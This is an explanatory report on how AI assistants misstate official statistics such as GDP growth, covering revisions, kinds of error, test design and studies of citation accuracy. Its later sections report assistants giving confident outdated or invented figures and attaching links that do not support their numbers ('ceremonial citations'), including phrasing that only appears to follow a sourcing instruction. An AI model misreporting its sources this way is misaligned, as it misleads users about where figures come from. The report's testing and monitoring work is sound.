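# Keeping official statistics trustworthy when AI systems produce and repeat wrong figures

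## What official statistics are and how AI assistants come to misstate them

Official statistics are figures that government agencies and international bodies publish under set professional rules, on subjects such as prices, jobs, population, health and public finances. In most countries, a national statistical office does most of this work, such as the Office for National Statistics in Britain. The United States divides it among several agencies, including the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces. Central banks use these figures to set interest rates, governments use them to raise pensions, and voters use them to judge both.

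A growing number of people now get official figures from AI assistants, which are chatbots built on large language models that answer questions in ordinary language. The figure an assistant gives is often right, but sometimes the agency has since replaced it, it measures something else, or no agency ever published it. The assistant words its answer the same way in every case. The next section covers how often these errors happen. Many of them come from losing part of an official figure, so it helps to know first what an official figure consists of.

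### What makes a figure official

The word "official" describes how a figure was produced and does not guarantee that it is right. A growth rate that a finance minister mentions at a press conference is not an official statistic, even if it later proves more accurate than the statistical agency's estimate, because the minister does not work under the agency's rules on method, timing and openness.

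The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), a two-page list of ten principles, is the nearest thing to a common rulebook. Statistics Poland's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* says that the UN's regional commission for Europe adopted the text in 1992, the UN Statistical Commission adopted it worldwide in 1994, and the General Assembly followed in January 2014. Under the principles, agencies owe citizens useful figures on an impartial basis. They should choose their methods on professional and scientific grounds, and publish their sources and methods so that readers can interpret the data correctly. They should keep what people and firms tell them confidential and use it only for statistics. The laws they work under should be public. Other principles cover the choice of data sources, coordination between agencies and common international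 concepts.

Principle 4 of the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics entitles agencies to comment when others misinterpret or misuse their statistics. The principle dates from the early 1990s and cannot have been written with chatbots in mind, but its wording covers them. The General Assembly resolution endorsing the principles is not binding, and the Assembly itself stressed that they need laws and institutions behind them to work.

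BEA's *Release Schedule* sets the day and minute of each publication in advance, usually 8:30 in the morning, so that a government cannot delay bad numbers or rush out good ones. A federal shutdown in October and November 2025 disrupted the schedule, and BEA explained the delay in the late release itself, *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026).

Agencies also publish their methods, sometimes in minute detail. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), published three months before the changes it described, even specifies the price index the agency uses to adjust spending on professional association dues for inflation.

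BEA plans regular revisions to its statistics. Early estimates rest on incomplete data, so each autumn the agency adds fuller sources and better methods and typically revises the past five years (BEA, 2026). The 2026 revision covered the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026. Corrections of errors are separate from these revisions. BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* lists the tables in which the agency corrected some industry figures for 2015 to 2018, and notes that the corrections did not change GDP.

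### One quarter, four values

US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 shows what this means for a single number. BEA has published it four times.

| Published | Estimate | Growth at an annual rate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | Advance | 2.0% | |
| 28 May 2026 | Second | 1.6% | Lower investment and consumer spending |
| 25 June 2026 | Third | 2.1% | Newly arrived source data |
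| 30 September 2026 | Annual update | 2.5% | Fuller data and new methods for five years of accounts |

The April value comes from BEA's first release for the quarter, and the May cut from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA raised the figure again in June. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), a release about the following quarter, mentions the current value only briefly, with "revised" in brackets after it.

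Each of the four was the best estimate the agency could make on its date, and none was a mistake. Statisticians use several terms to tell such estimates apart. A series is one measure followed over time with a fixed definition, area and unit. The series here is real GDP growth for the United States, where "real" means that the agency has removed the effect of rising prices. The reference period is the time the figure describes, here January to March 2026, whatever the date of publication. A vintage is the series as it stood on a given day, and a revision is the change from one vintage to the next. A figure's metadata is the information needed to interpret it, namely its definition, unit, area, period, method, source and status.

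The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the series in its public database, FRED. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) lists the series code, the quarterly frequency, and the unit, "Percent Change from Preceding Period, Seasonally Adjusted Annual Rate". The April version gives 2.0 for the first quarter of 2026. By 25 June, FRED showed 2.1 for the same quarter under the same code. A program that kept the April number would have an outdated value with a correct label.

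A revision can turn a reported contraction into growth. In both of those vintages, the US economy shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025. The update of 29 September 2026 changed that to growth of 0.1%, the value shown in the chart by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

A growth figure is incomplete without a publication date because BEA revises its estimates. "BEA's second estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 1.6%" will remain true, but "The economy grew 1.6% in the first quarter of 2026" stopped matching the official series within a month.

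### How a language model produces a number

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment (a word, part of a word, a digit or a few digits), the software picks one, and the process repeats. Training adjusts billions of internal values until the predictions fit a very large body of text. When someone asks for a GDP growth rate and the assistant has no outside source to consult, the model generates the number as a likely continuation, like the rest of the sentence, rather than looking it up in a stored table.

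This works tolerably for figures that the training text repeats often and consistently, but it repeats revised figures neither often nor consistently. Text from 2026 contains all four values for first-quarter growth, often labelled only "first-quarter GDP". The early estimates probably got most of the press coverage, so a superseded value may well be the most likely output. If a model's training text ended in August 2026, it cannot have included 2.5% as the answer. For an obscure series, such as a regional unemployment rate from years ago, the training text may contain almost no relevant information, but the model still produces a number of a plausible size.

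Many assistants also look things up while they answer. The software sends a query to a search engine, or to a statistical database through an API (an interface through which software requests data directly). It may do this using MCP, an open standard that connects assistants to outside tools. The software then adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes the answer from them. Lookup removes the dependence on old training text, but it introduces new sources of error. The query may request the wrong series, the search may return a bad page, or the model may write a similar number that seems more plausible instead of copying the one it was given.

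Statisticians have raised this problem in connection with their own use of the technology. In *Generative AI and official statistics*, Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues (2024) warned that language models used inside statistical offices can reproduce errors in their training data, and that their outputs are difficult to trace back to the inputs. They saw this as a threat to the accuracy, impartiality and trust that the UN principles are meant to protect. Tracing an output is even harder for members of the public because, unlike the statistician, they don't know which data went in.

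### Five kinds of error

An invented figure does not match any figure that an agency has published. For example, an assistant might say that the US economy grew 3.1% in the first quarter of 2026, when none of the four values BEA has published for that quarter is 3.1%. Invented figures are the clearest case of what researchers call numeric hallucination, in which a language model states a number that does not match the available data.

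An assistant may repeat an official figure that has since been revised. If it reports a 0.6% contraction for early 2025, it is using the number in BEA's tables before the September update, and it gets the direction of the economy wrong. Readers will have trouble catching this error because a search for the number will turn up many reputable articles that contain it.

Other answers give a correct, current number that belongs to a different series or is in a different unit. The summary table in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows real GDP growth of 4.3% and, one row down, current-dollar GDP growth of 6.2%. The current-dollar figure includes price increases, so an assistant that reports it as "GDP growth" overstates the expansion by almost half. Assistants can also confuse units. American growth rates are annual rates, which express how much the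 economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. The June estimate of 2.1% for the first quarter corresponds to growth of about 0.5% in the quarter itself. Many other countries headline the plain quarterly rate, so an assistant that compares the two without converting them makes American growth look roughly four times as fast as it was.

A model can also misstate a statistic by accurately copying a source that is wrong. Even Keel News (2026) reported that BEA's third estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 0.7%, unchanged from the second, but BEA had lowered it to 0.5%. The article looks careful, since it names the agency, the release date and the earlier estimates, and 0.7% had been the official figure a few weeks before. It also calls the third estimate final, but BEA revised the figure again in September, to 0.2%.

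In the remaining case, the source is right but the assistant changes the number or its meaning when writing the answer. In BEA's November release, real GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 was "revised up 0.9 percentage point", from 3.4% to 4.3%. A summary that changed this to "revised up 0.9%" would wrongly describe a change from 3.4% to about 3.43%. Other errors of this kind include swapped digits, a dropped minus sign, and "million" changed to "billion".

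It is not always possible to tell from a wrong answer which kind of error produced it. An assistant that puts third-quarter growth at 3.4%, for example, may have drawn on an article from before 25 November, when that was the official figure. Or it may have opened the November release, which gives 4.3% in its first sentence, and transposed the digits. A more recent source would correct the first error but not the second, which someone can catch only by comparing the answer with the release. It is useful to keep the five kinds of error separate because the remedy can depend on the kind.

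### Quality along the whole path

Statistical agencies have traditionally looked after the quality of their figures up to publication. In July 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also publishes its own statistics, argued that this is no longer enough. When a reader gets a figure through an AI assistant, several systems retrieve, interpret and rephrase it, and along the way it can lose its reference period, revision note, method or the name of its producer. On this view, quality depends on the entire chain from producer to reader, because a figure that was accurate when published can still mislead the person who receives it.

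The argument fits the errors above well, since all but the invented figure start from an official number. The OECD's experimental support for it is more indirect. The OECD says that AI systems have no built-in way to register that a source has been revised or withdrawn, and cites a 2025 experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles thirty times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. But the experiment covered journal articles, and the OECD says only that the same "may" hold for superseded statistics. It also cites a 2024 study by Yun and colleagues in which retrieval was 90.7% accurate on well-structured policy text and 85.6% accurate on a less structured collection. The difference is modest, and the study tested policy text rather than tables of figures, but it gives agencies some reason to publish in structured formats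 such as SDMX, the international standard for exchanging official figures together with their metadata.

The OECD admits that there is no clear empirical answer yet on how all this affects public trust. Plain-language answers might bring official figures to people who would never open a statistical table, but they might also separate those figures from the institution that gave people a reason to believe them.

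It proposes that statistical offices become stewards of the chain by publishing data that AI systems can use reliably and monitoring what happens to the figures afterwards. But agencies control only the first part of the chain. The companies behind the assistants decide what the software retrieves, which caveats appear in the answer and whether it names the agency. An office that monitors those answers may well find that assistants keep leaving out its revision notes, and it will then have to persuade the companies to restore them.

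## Testing how often AI assistants report official figures correctly

A statistical agency that wants an AI company to fix its assistant has to show how often the assistant gets official figures wrong, and on which questions. Published results vary widely. In one test ChatGPT was right 14% of the time, and in another Claude answered 100 questions without an error. The tests covered different assistants and topics and used different rules for what counted as right, so readers need those details to interpret either result.

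### Choosing the questions

Growth rates for large economies are obvious test questions and easy to check, but people also ask about asthma in one county or earnings after one degree course. Staff who answer public enquiries know what people ask and can help choose the questions. The U.S. Digital Corps, a US government programme for early-career technologists, asked the team behind USAspending, the federal spending database, about frequent questions and common misunderstandings before choosing 22 test questions. For CDC PLACES, a set of local health estimates, it wrote questions around known sources of confusion. For example, some measures have both a raw and an age-adjusted value, and the 2024 release contains data for 2022.

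Specialists should also check the questions and the reference answers. America's DataHub (2025), a consortium that runs projects on US federal data, set out to write question-and-answer pairs covering a representative sample of federal statistics. One lesson it drew from such work is that experts must review both the question and the answer in each pair. A wrong reference answer does more damage than a missing one, because it lowers the scores of assistants that give the right figure.

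A tester must also decide which skill to measure. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tests coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code, on 30 requests for data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Each request names the dataset to use. Naming the dataset isolates the work of selecting and calculating, but it removes much of the risk of picking the wrong series, which is a large part of the danger for someone who types "unemployment in Spain" into a chatbot. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* tests a harder skill, with 35 questions that require a model to compute its own estimates from individual survey records, using the correct weights. A high score on either test would not show that an assistant reports published figures correctly to ordinary users.

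### Fixing the right answer and its vintage

US growth in the first quarter of 2026 has had four official values. A tester who wrote down 2.1% in July and ran the test in October would mark an assistant wrong for giving the current 2.5%. Each reference answer therefore needs a vintage (the date the figure was published) as well as a series code, a reference period and a unit.

The Eurostat test freezes the data so that later revisions by Eurostat cannot change anyone's score. Its designers saved copies of seven datasets on 31 August 2026, calculated every correct answer from those copies and never sent them to the model. They also gave each task a tolerance suited to its unit. Freezing works less well for an assistant that searches the live web, since it may find a newer value than the one on the answer sheet. For such assistants, the tester has to save the official value again on each day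 of testing, and should keep the older values to recognise outdated answers.

With those records, a tester can usually sort a wrong answer into one of the five kinds of error:

| Kind of error | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Invented figure | The number appears in no vintage of any series the question could mean |
| Outdated figure | The number equals an earlier vintage of the right series |
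| Wrong series or unit | The number is official and current but has a different definition, area or unit |
| Faithful copy of a wrong source | The cited page has the same number, and the agency's release does not |
| Right source, altered answer | The cited page has the right number, and the answer does not |

It can be hard to tell whether an AI tool's answer is invented or outdated. In the slides *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025), of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), showed a debt figure of 117.1 that an AI tool had produced. The IMF's own publication gave 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The tool's figure could be invented, or it could be an older estimate of gross debt, and only a search through past versions of the data would settle which.

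### Asking and recording

An assistant uses the whole conversation so far to produce each answer, so repeating a question in the same chat is not a new attempt. The Digital Corps asked each of its questions ten times, always in a new chat, and graded the answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. Counting "no answer" separately is useful because a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident wrong number may stop searching.

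Tests may need to repeat each question even when developers set a model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next fragment of text. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for US GDP growth in past quarters. Answers for the same quarter had a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points at the normal temperature and 0.76 at zero.

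For each answer, testers should record the product and model version, the date, the language, whether web search was on, and the full reply with its sources. The product matters because a model reached through a developer interface may have no search tool, while the consumer product built on the same model does. Language can also affect the answer. In a July 2026 test, ChatGPT gave the current German tax rate on restaurant meals when asked in German and an outdated one when asked in English.

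### How much a percentage can tell

Suppose an assistant answers 40 of 50 questions correctly, or 80%. The 50 questions stand in for all those the tester might have asked, and a different 50 would have produced a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range for the underlying rate. If p is the share of correct answers, n the number of questions and z equals 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the range are

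(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the numerator is 0.838 ± 0.117 and the denominator is 1.077, so the range is about 67% to 89%. An assistant that scored 74% on the same questions could easily be just as good. With 400 questions, the range for a score of 80% would be about 76% to 84%.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. If an assistant has found an outdated page once, it will probably find it again. Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each question is asked and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. Suppose a test asks five questions ten times each and 40 of the 50 answers are correct. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 50 answers carry about as much information as nine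 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 48% to 95%.

Repeating each question is still worthwhile because it shows how consistent an assistant's answers are. Two assistants can both score 50% if one always gets the same half of the questions right and the other gets each question right half the time. Asking again helps only users of the second.

No formula corrects for a poor choice of questions. The confidence interval estimates how far chance could have moved the score, assuming the questions are a fair sample of what people ask. Questions designed to make an assistant fail can reveal its weaknesses, but the failure rate on them will not be the rate that ordinary users encounter.

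### What a model recalls without searching

Crane and colleagues tested how well a model recalls economic data. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, with no web access, for quarterly values of four US series going back to the 1940s, repeating each query ten times and averaging the answers. The table gives the root mean square error for three decades, in percentage points. This measures the typical size of an error, giving extra weight to large ones.

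| Decade | Unemployment rate | Consumer price inflation | Real GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For unemployment since the 1990s, the typical error is smaller than the tenth of a point to which the US government rounds the rate. For GDP growth, an error of one point is half the size of a normal year's growth. The model followed booms and recessions but missed most of the swings from quarter to quarter. It did better on unemployment partly because unemployment changes slowly, so a rough estimate of the trend will be close, whereas GDP growth can jump by several points in three months. Crane and colleagues point out that volatility may also explain some of the model's greater accuracy for later decades, because the economy was more turbulent in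 the earlier ones.

The study also found that the model mixed first published and revised figures. The researchers asked it for the fully revised value of GDP growth for the years 1980 to 2019 and compared its answers with both the first published value and the revised one. The answers behaved like a weighted average, with about 59% of the weight on the revised value and 41% on the first. When the researchers asked for the first published value instead, about 34% of the weight still fell on the revised one. With the first set of weights, a model that had seen both 2.0% and 2.5% for the first quarter of 2026 would answer 2.3%, a rate that BEA has never published for that quarter. A tester would log that answer as invented, although it derives from two real figures. However, the researchers averaged ten answers before fitting the weights, so a model that gave the old value on some tries and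 the new one on others would produce the same result without blending them in any single answer.

The model's answers were generally closer to first releases than to revised data. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.55 points when asked for the first value and 1.07 when asked for the revised one. The researchers suggest that online news since 2000 may have made first releases more common in the training text. That fits the concern that an assistant relying on memory will tend to repeat superseded growth rates.

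The model was less accurate on recent figures. Errors on most of the series roughly doubled over the year before its training data ended in April 2024, perhaps because books and papers about a quarter take time to appear. For later quarters, the model gave forecasts. The prompt had told it to estimate if it was unsure and to give a single number. The researchers added such instructions after early attempts produced many ranges and refusals, so their results cannot show how often the model would have declined to answer without them.

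In another part of the study, the researchers asked the model to imagine it was a particular day in 2014 or early 2015 and name the latest month for which an agency had published data. They did this for 13 monthly indicators and collected ten answers to each question. On 20.2% of days, for at least one indicator, most answers named a month whose data had not yet been published. The rate for any single indicator was below 7%. The model more often made the opposite mistake of citing old data when newer figures were out. Both mistakes matter to a user who asks for "the latest" inflation rate.

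Most assistants now search the web, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from June 2024, so these error rates do not describe current products. Assistants can still make such errors when they answer from memory, either because search is turned off or because the software did not run a search.

### Asking consumer assistants for specific figures

On 4 and 5 June 2025, two data specialists asked a range of AI products for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), which they wrote for the Market Research Society, Britain's market research trade body, sets out the answers with screenshots. The table shows the official values from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and a selection of the replies.

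| Source of the answer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first try | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second try | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama without web access, first try | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
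| Llama without web access, fourth try | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.8 |

Whether ChatGPT's answer counts as correct depends on the scoring rule. It is wrong if all four quarters must be exact, half right if each quarter is scored separately, and entirely right if the tester allows a tenth of a point either way. The errors arose because the figures had been revised and ChatGPT cited an outdated ONS page. The ONS had two nearly identical pages online, one up to date and one with data that stopped in 2018. Copilot's first attempt may have gone wrong for a similar reason, as the testers believe, though its numbers match neither page.

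Other failures had nothing to do with vintages. Claude gave no figures even though its first source was the right ONS page, apparently because it had looked at the annual view of the data. Google's search summary put first-quarter growth at 9.6% and gave two alternative figures for each of the last two quarters, although the correct ONS page was the top search result. The summary may have mixed growth over a quarter with growth over a year. Google says that these summaries, called AI Overviews, have 2.5 billion users a month, according to *A benchmark for AI to build trust* by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

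One question cannot give an error rate, and quarterly GDP from 1973 is unusually obscure for a headline statistic. The test does show how much the errors can vary for a single question, and that a user who asked Copilot twice could get two different sets of numbers.

The IMF's test is the one that people quote most often for its low scores. The test appears in a paper by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, and the blog Conversable Economist (2026) reproduces the prompt and the results. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, from 2018 to 2025. They told it to use the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, a regular report with forecasts. They entered the prompt 25 times in all:

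| Set-up | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Once in each of ten conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Five times in one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages could be shares of single values or of country rows, but not of whole tables, because ten tables can only give multiples of 10% and five tables multiples of 20%. Each table has 56 values, covering seven countries over eight years. Scoring by country fits the results because 24 correct rows out of 70 is 34%, 12 out of 70 is 17%, and 5 out of 35 is 14%. The scoring rule matters because if a row counted only when all eight years were exact, ChatGPT could have had most of the individual numbers right and still scored 17%.

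Under either rule, the 17% is the most relevant of the three figures for ordinary users, who usually start a new chat. It comes from ten conversations about one table, and the values in a table are right or wrong together, so the sample is much closer to ten observations than to 560. The gap between 17% and 14% is too small to be meaningful. Still, loading the report clearly did not solve the problem, which is surprising. This is possibly because the report contains many tables of similar-looking growth rates, so the model still has to find the right one and copy 56 numbers from it.

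The IMF has an interest in the result because the same paper presents its own tool, StatGPT, which has the model write a database query instead of the figure itself. That does not make the measurement wrong, but a single prompt cannot show how accurately ChatGPT reports official figures in general. The paper's short-term remedy also suggests that wording matters, since it recommends a series of prompts that start with the broad subject, then settle on a dataset and finally ask for the values.

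Other testers have found that assistants handle definitions much better than numbers. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez, of the Urban Institute, an American policy research organisation, asked language models about public education and workforce data. The models explained terms well and could say broadly where to find data. The quality of their answers fell sharply when a question needed a specific value, such as enrolment at a particular school, and fell further when it needed code. In the Digital Corps trial of July 2025, ChatGPT answered 93% of questions about the methods behind CDC PLACES correctly, but 73% of its attempts to retrieve a value were wrong. Many web pages explain methods in similar words, whereas a particular county's rate may appear only in an interactive table that the assistant's search tool cannot open. A correct explanation of a statistic is therefore poor evidence that the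 value given with it is right.

### Figures that have recently changed

The most favourable results for assistants come from a larger and more recent comparison. *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, an article on the search trade site Search Engine World, tested 15 assistants in early July 2026 on 50 questions in German and in English, using the default consumer settings. The answers to 44 questions had recently changed. The other six had not, among them the US federal minimum wage and Germany's standard rate of value-added tax.

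The assistants made no errors in 195 answers about unchanged facts, even though one was a trick question. An official commission had recommended raising Germany's broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94, and the press had discussed it widely, but no government had enacted it. All 15 assistants gave €18.36. On the changed facts, they gave 242 outdated or wrong answers. The article reports this as 16%, but it divides by all 1,500 answers, including 180 about facts that had not changed. Without those, the rate is 242 out of 1,320, or 18%.

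Claude gave no outdated or wrong answers out of 100, Meta AI and DeepSeek gave 3 each, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 16, Perplexity 21 and Copilot 52. Claude's true error rate may still be above zero. The 100 answers came from 50 questions asked in two languages, and the Wilson interval for 50 questions without an error extends to about 7%. The gap between Claude and Copilot is far too wide to be due to chance.

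The author concludes that assistants which searched for every question stayed current and those which relied on stored knowledge did not. Copilot is an exception, since it visibly searched and still came last. Searching helps only if the assistant finds a current page and prefers it to older ones. Despite the article's headline, not all the errors were outdated figures. Perplexity gave €12,816 for Germany's basic tax allowance, which was €12,348 in 2026 and €12,096 in 2025.

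One person did the scoring, and the author calls the counts directional. Only six of the changed facts were prices or official amounts, and the others included office-holders, laws and products such as phone models. None was a routinely revised economic series, which is harder to keep up with than a minimum wage.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from October 2026, comes closer to what an agency would need to monitor assistants over time. Fact-checkers and data scientists at Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and scored the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. For the first report, they hand-marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and asylum support.

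Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring fault was again that models presented old information as current. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For statistics, the equivalent fault is leaving out the area a figure covers. Asking the questions once a day can reveal an assistant that is wrong one day and right the next, which a single session would miss. Most of the 22 questions were not about statistics, so Full Fact's findings show which faults to look for but not how often assistants get official figures wrong.

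### Keeping a result up to date

ChatGPT gave nearly correct 1973 growth rates one day and declined to answer the same question on a later day. Companies change their products without notice, and none of the tests above covers a model released after October 2026. An agency that quotes a test figure from 2025 to an AI company in December 2026 should expect to hear that the product no longer exists.

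Old reference periods create a separate problem, because a model may have seen the answers in training. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026), a San Francisco Fed paper, reports that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation compare well with standard methods when researchers ask it to pretend that it is living in the past. Forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale. Forecasting differs from reporting a published number, but a test of reporting has the same weakness if it contains only well-known figures from years ago. It should include some figures that agencies published within the past few weeks.

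*AI-ready data*, by USAFacts, an American non-profit that presents government data, calls on agencies to publish their own test sets and run them regularly. Publishing a test set lets outsiders check the questions, but the answers may also end up in training data, and a model can then score well without being any better at finding figures. An agency could publish its method and some of its questions and keep the rest private, replacing them as their reference periods age.

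When a new version arrives, the agency should ask it the same questions and count how many answers changed between right and wrong, which is more informative than comparing two percentages. Suppose the old version answered 40 of 50 questions correctly and the new one 44, with six answers going from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If the two versions were equally good, eight changed answers would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 29% of the time by chance. The agency would need more questions before it could tell the company that the new version was better.

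## Following an assistant's citation back to the source of a number

An assistant that searches the web usually puts links beside its figures. These look like a statistician's footnotes, but they may not show where a number came from, because the model can take a number from one place and link to another. Few people find out, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

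### How an assistant picks its pages

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The records include the search queries, results and cited pages, so they cover steps that users rarely look at. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a recent model from each company through its developer interface.

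The model starts by either answering from memory or requesting a search. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of such a gap comes from the instructions a company gives its model, and the rest comes from the model itself. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. So one assistant may search for the answer to a question about unemployment while another answers the same question from memory.

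If the model searches, it turns the question into short queries. The typical number per question ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. Shortening can remove the words that identify a series. A request for the latest seasonally adjusted unemployment rate in Scotland could become "Scotland unemployment rate 2026", which matches a news article or an old briefing as well as it matches the official table. Later queries reuse words from earlier results, so a poor first result may affect what the assistant finds next.

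Each assistant's search engine then returns a limited number of pages, and the researchers found that each engine favoured particular sites. The model writes its answer from these pages and adds links. If the search engine does not return the agency's table, the assistant is unlikely to link to it, however good the table is.

Searching does not always improve the answer either. Amani and colleagues used an automated grader to score each model's factual accuracy out of five, with and without search, on the prompts for which that model had chosen to search. Search raised GPT-5.3's score from 2.81 to 3.50 but slightly lowered Claude's, from 3.41 to 3.29.

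### Why a link is weak evidence

A number in an assistant's answer can come from the linked page, another page in the search results or the model's training, and it looks the same in each case. Amani and colleagues could match many claims to the cited pages. Other claims matched only pages that the assistant had retrieved but had not cited. Claims that matched none of the results, and so probably came from training, had poor accuracy.

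Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved text, and found that whether it attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) concludes that a well-formed citation is not by itself evidence that a statement is grounded in the cited source. A model could recall 2.1% for first-quarter growth from an old article and attach a link to a BEA release that gives 2.5%.

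For most purposes, a reader does not need to know which text the model used. If the linked page gives the same number for the same series and reference period, the link is useful even if the model produced the number from memory. But the number on the page may be copied or made up, so finding it there is only part of the check.

### Tracing a number to its producer

1. Open the link. It should lead to a particular page or table. Assistants sometimes link to a site's front page, and occasionally to an address that does not exist.
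2. Find the number. Search the page for the digits, then for rounded versions, and check that the unit, area and reference period match the answer. Some agencies use interactive tables, where the figure appears only after the reader has chosen an area and a period. If the number is missing, the citation has failed, although the number may still be right.
3. Find out who collected the data. The name is often in a note under a table or a link in the text. "According to a study", with no study named, does not count.
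4. Find out when and how. A producer can state which survey or records it used, which period the figure describes and when it published the figure.
5. Follow each named source in the same way, and stop only at the organisation that collected the data or calculated the figure. Then compare the number with the one that organisation gives now.

An Even Keel News article misreported US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 and named BEA as the producer of the figure. If an assistant copied the number and linked to the article, a reader who followed the link would find the same number credited to BEA, and would have to open BEA's own release to discover the mistake.

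A link to the FRED database would have been better than a news article, because it identifies the exact series. FRED is still a copy of BEA's data. When a figure will go into a report or a speech, it is worth going one step further to BEA's own page, because revisions appear there first.

Sometimes a citation can't be traced to an original source. In June 2025, Gemini answered a question from Radio France about Elon Musk by citing a Wikipedia page. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*, so the journalist checking the answer could not establish where the claim came from. It is sensible to leave out a statistic that can't be traced, even if many other pages carry it, because they may all have copied it from one place.

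### How often citations fail

The Musk example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, using 30 questions that audiences had asked. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025 and rated 2,709 of them on accuracy, sourcing and other criteria.

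Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. The rate of serious sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

These rates count an answer as failing if the cited page did not support it, if it had no sources or if it credited a broadcaster without evidence. The last two faults account for much of Gemini's high rate. Evaluators found no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and incorrect or unverifiable phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" in 54%. The questions began with an instruction like "Use RTVE sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed this instruction only in its wording. Ordinary users rarely write such instructions, so they would probably see fewer of these phrases.

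The Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports and received a detailed reply full of figures. Neither of the two cited sources contained many of the numbers, and SRF's journalists found them nearly impossible to verify. Gemini cited an eBay listing when the American broadcaster NPR asked it about Chinese exports. Other answers had too many links. Perplexity attached 19 to an answer about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

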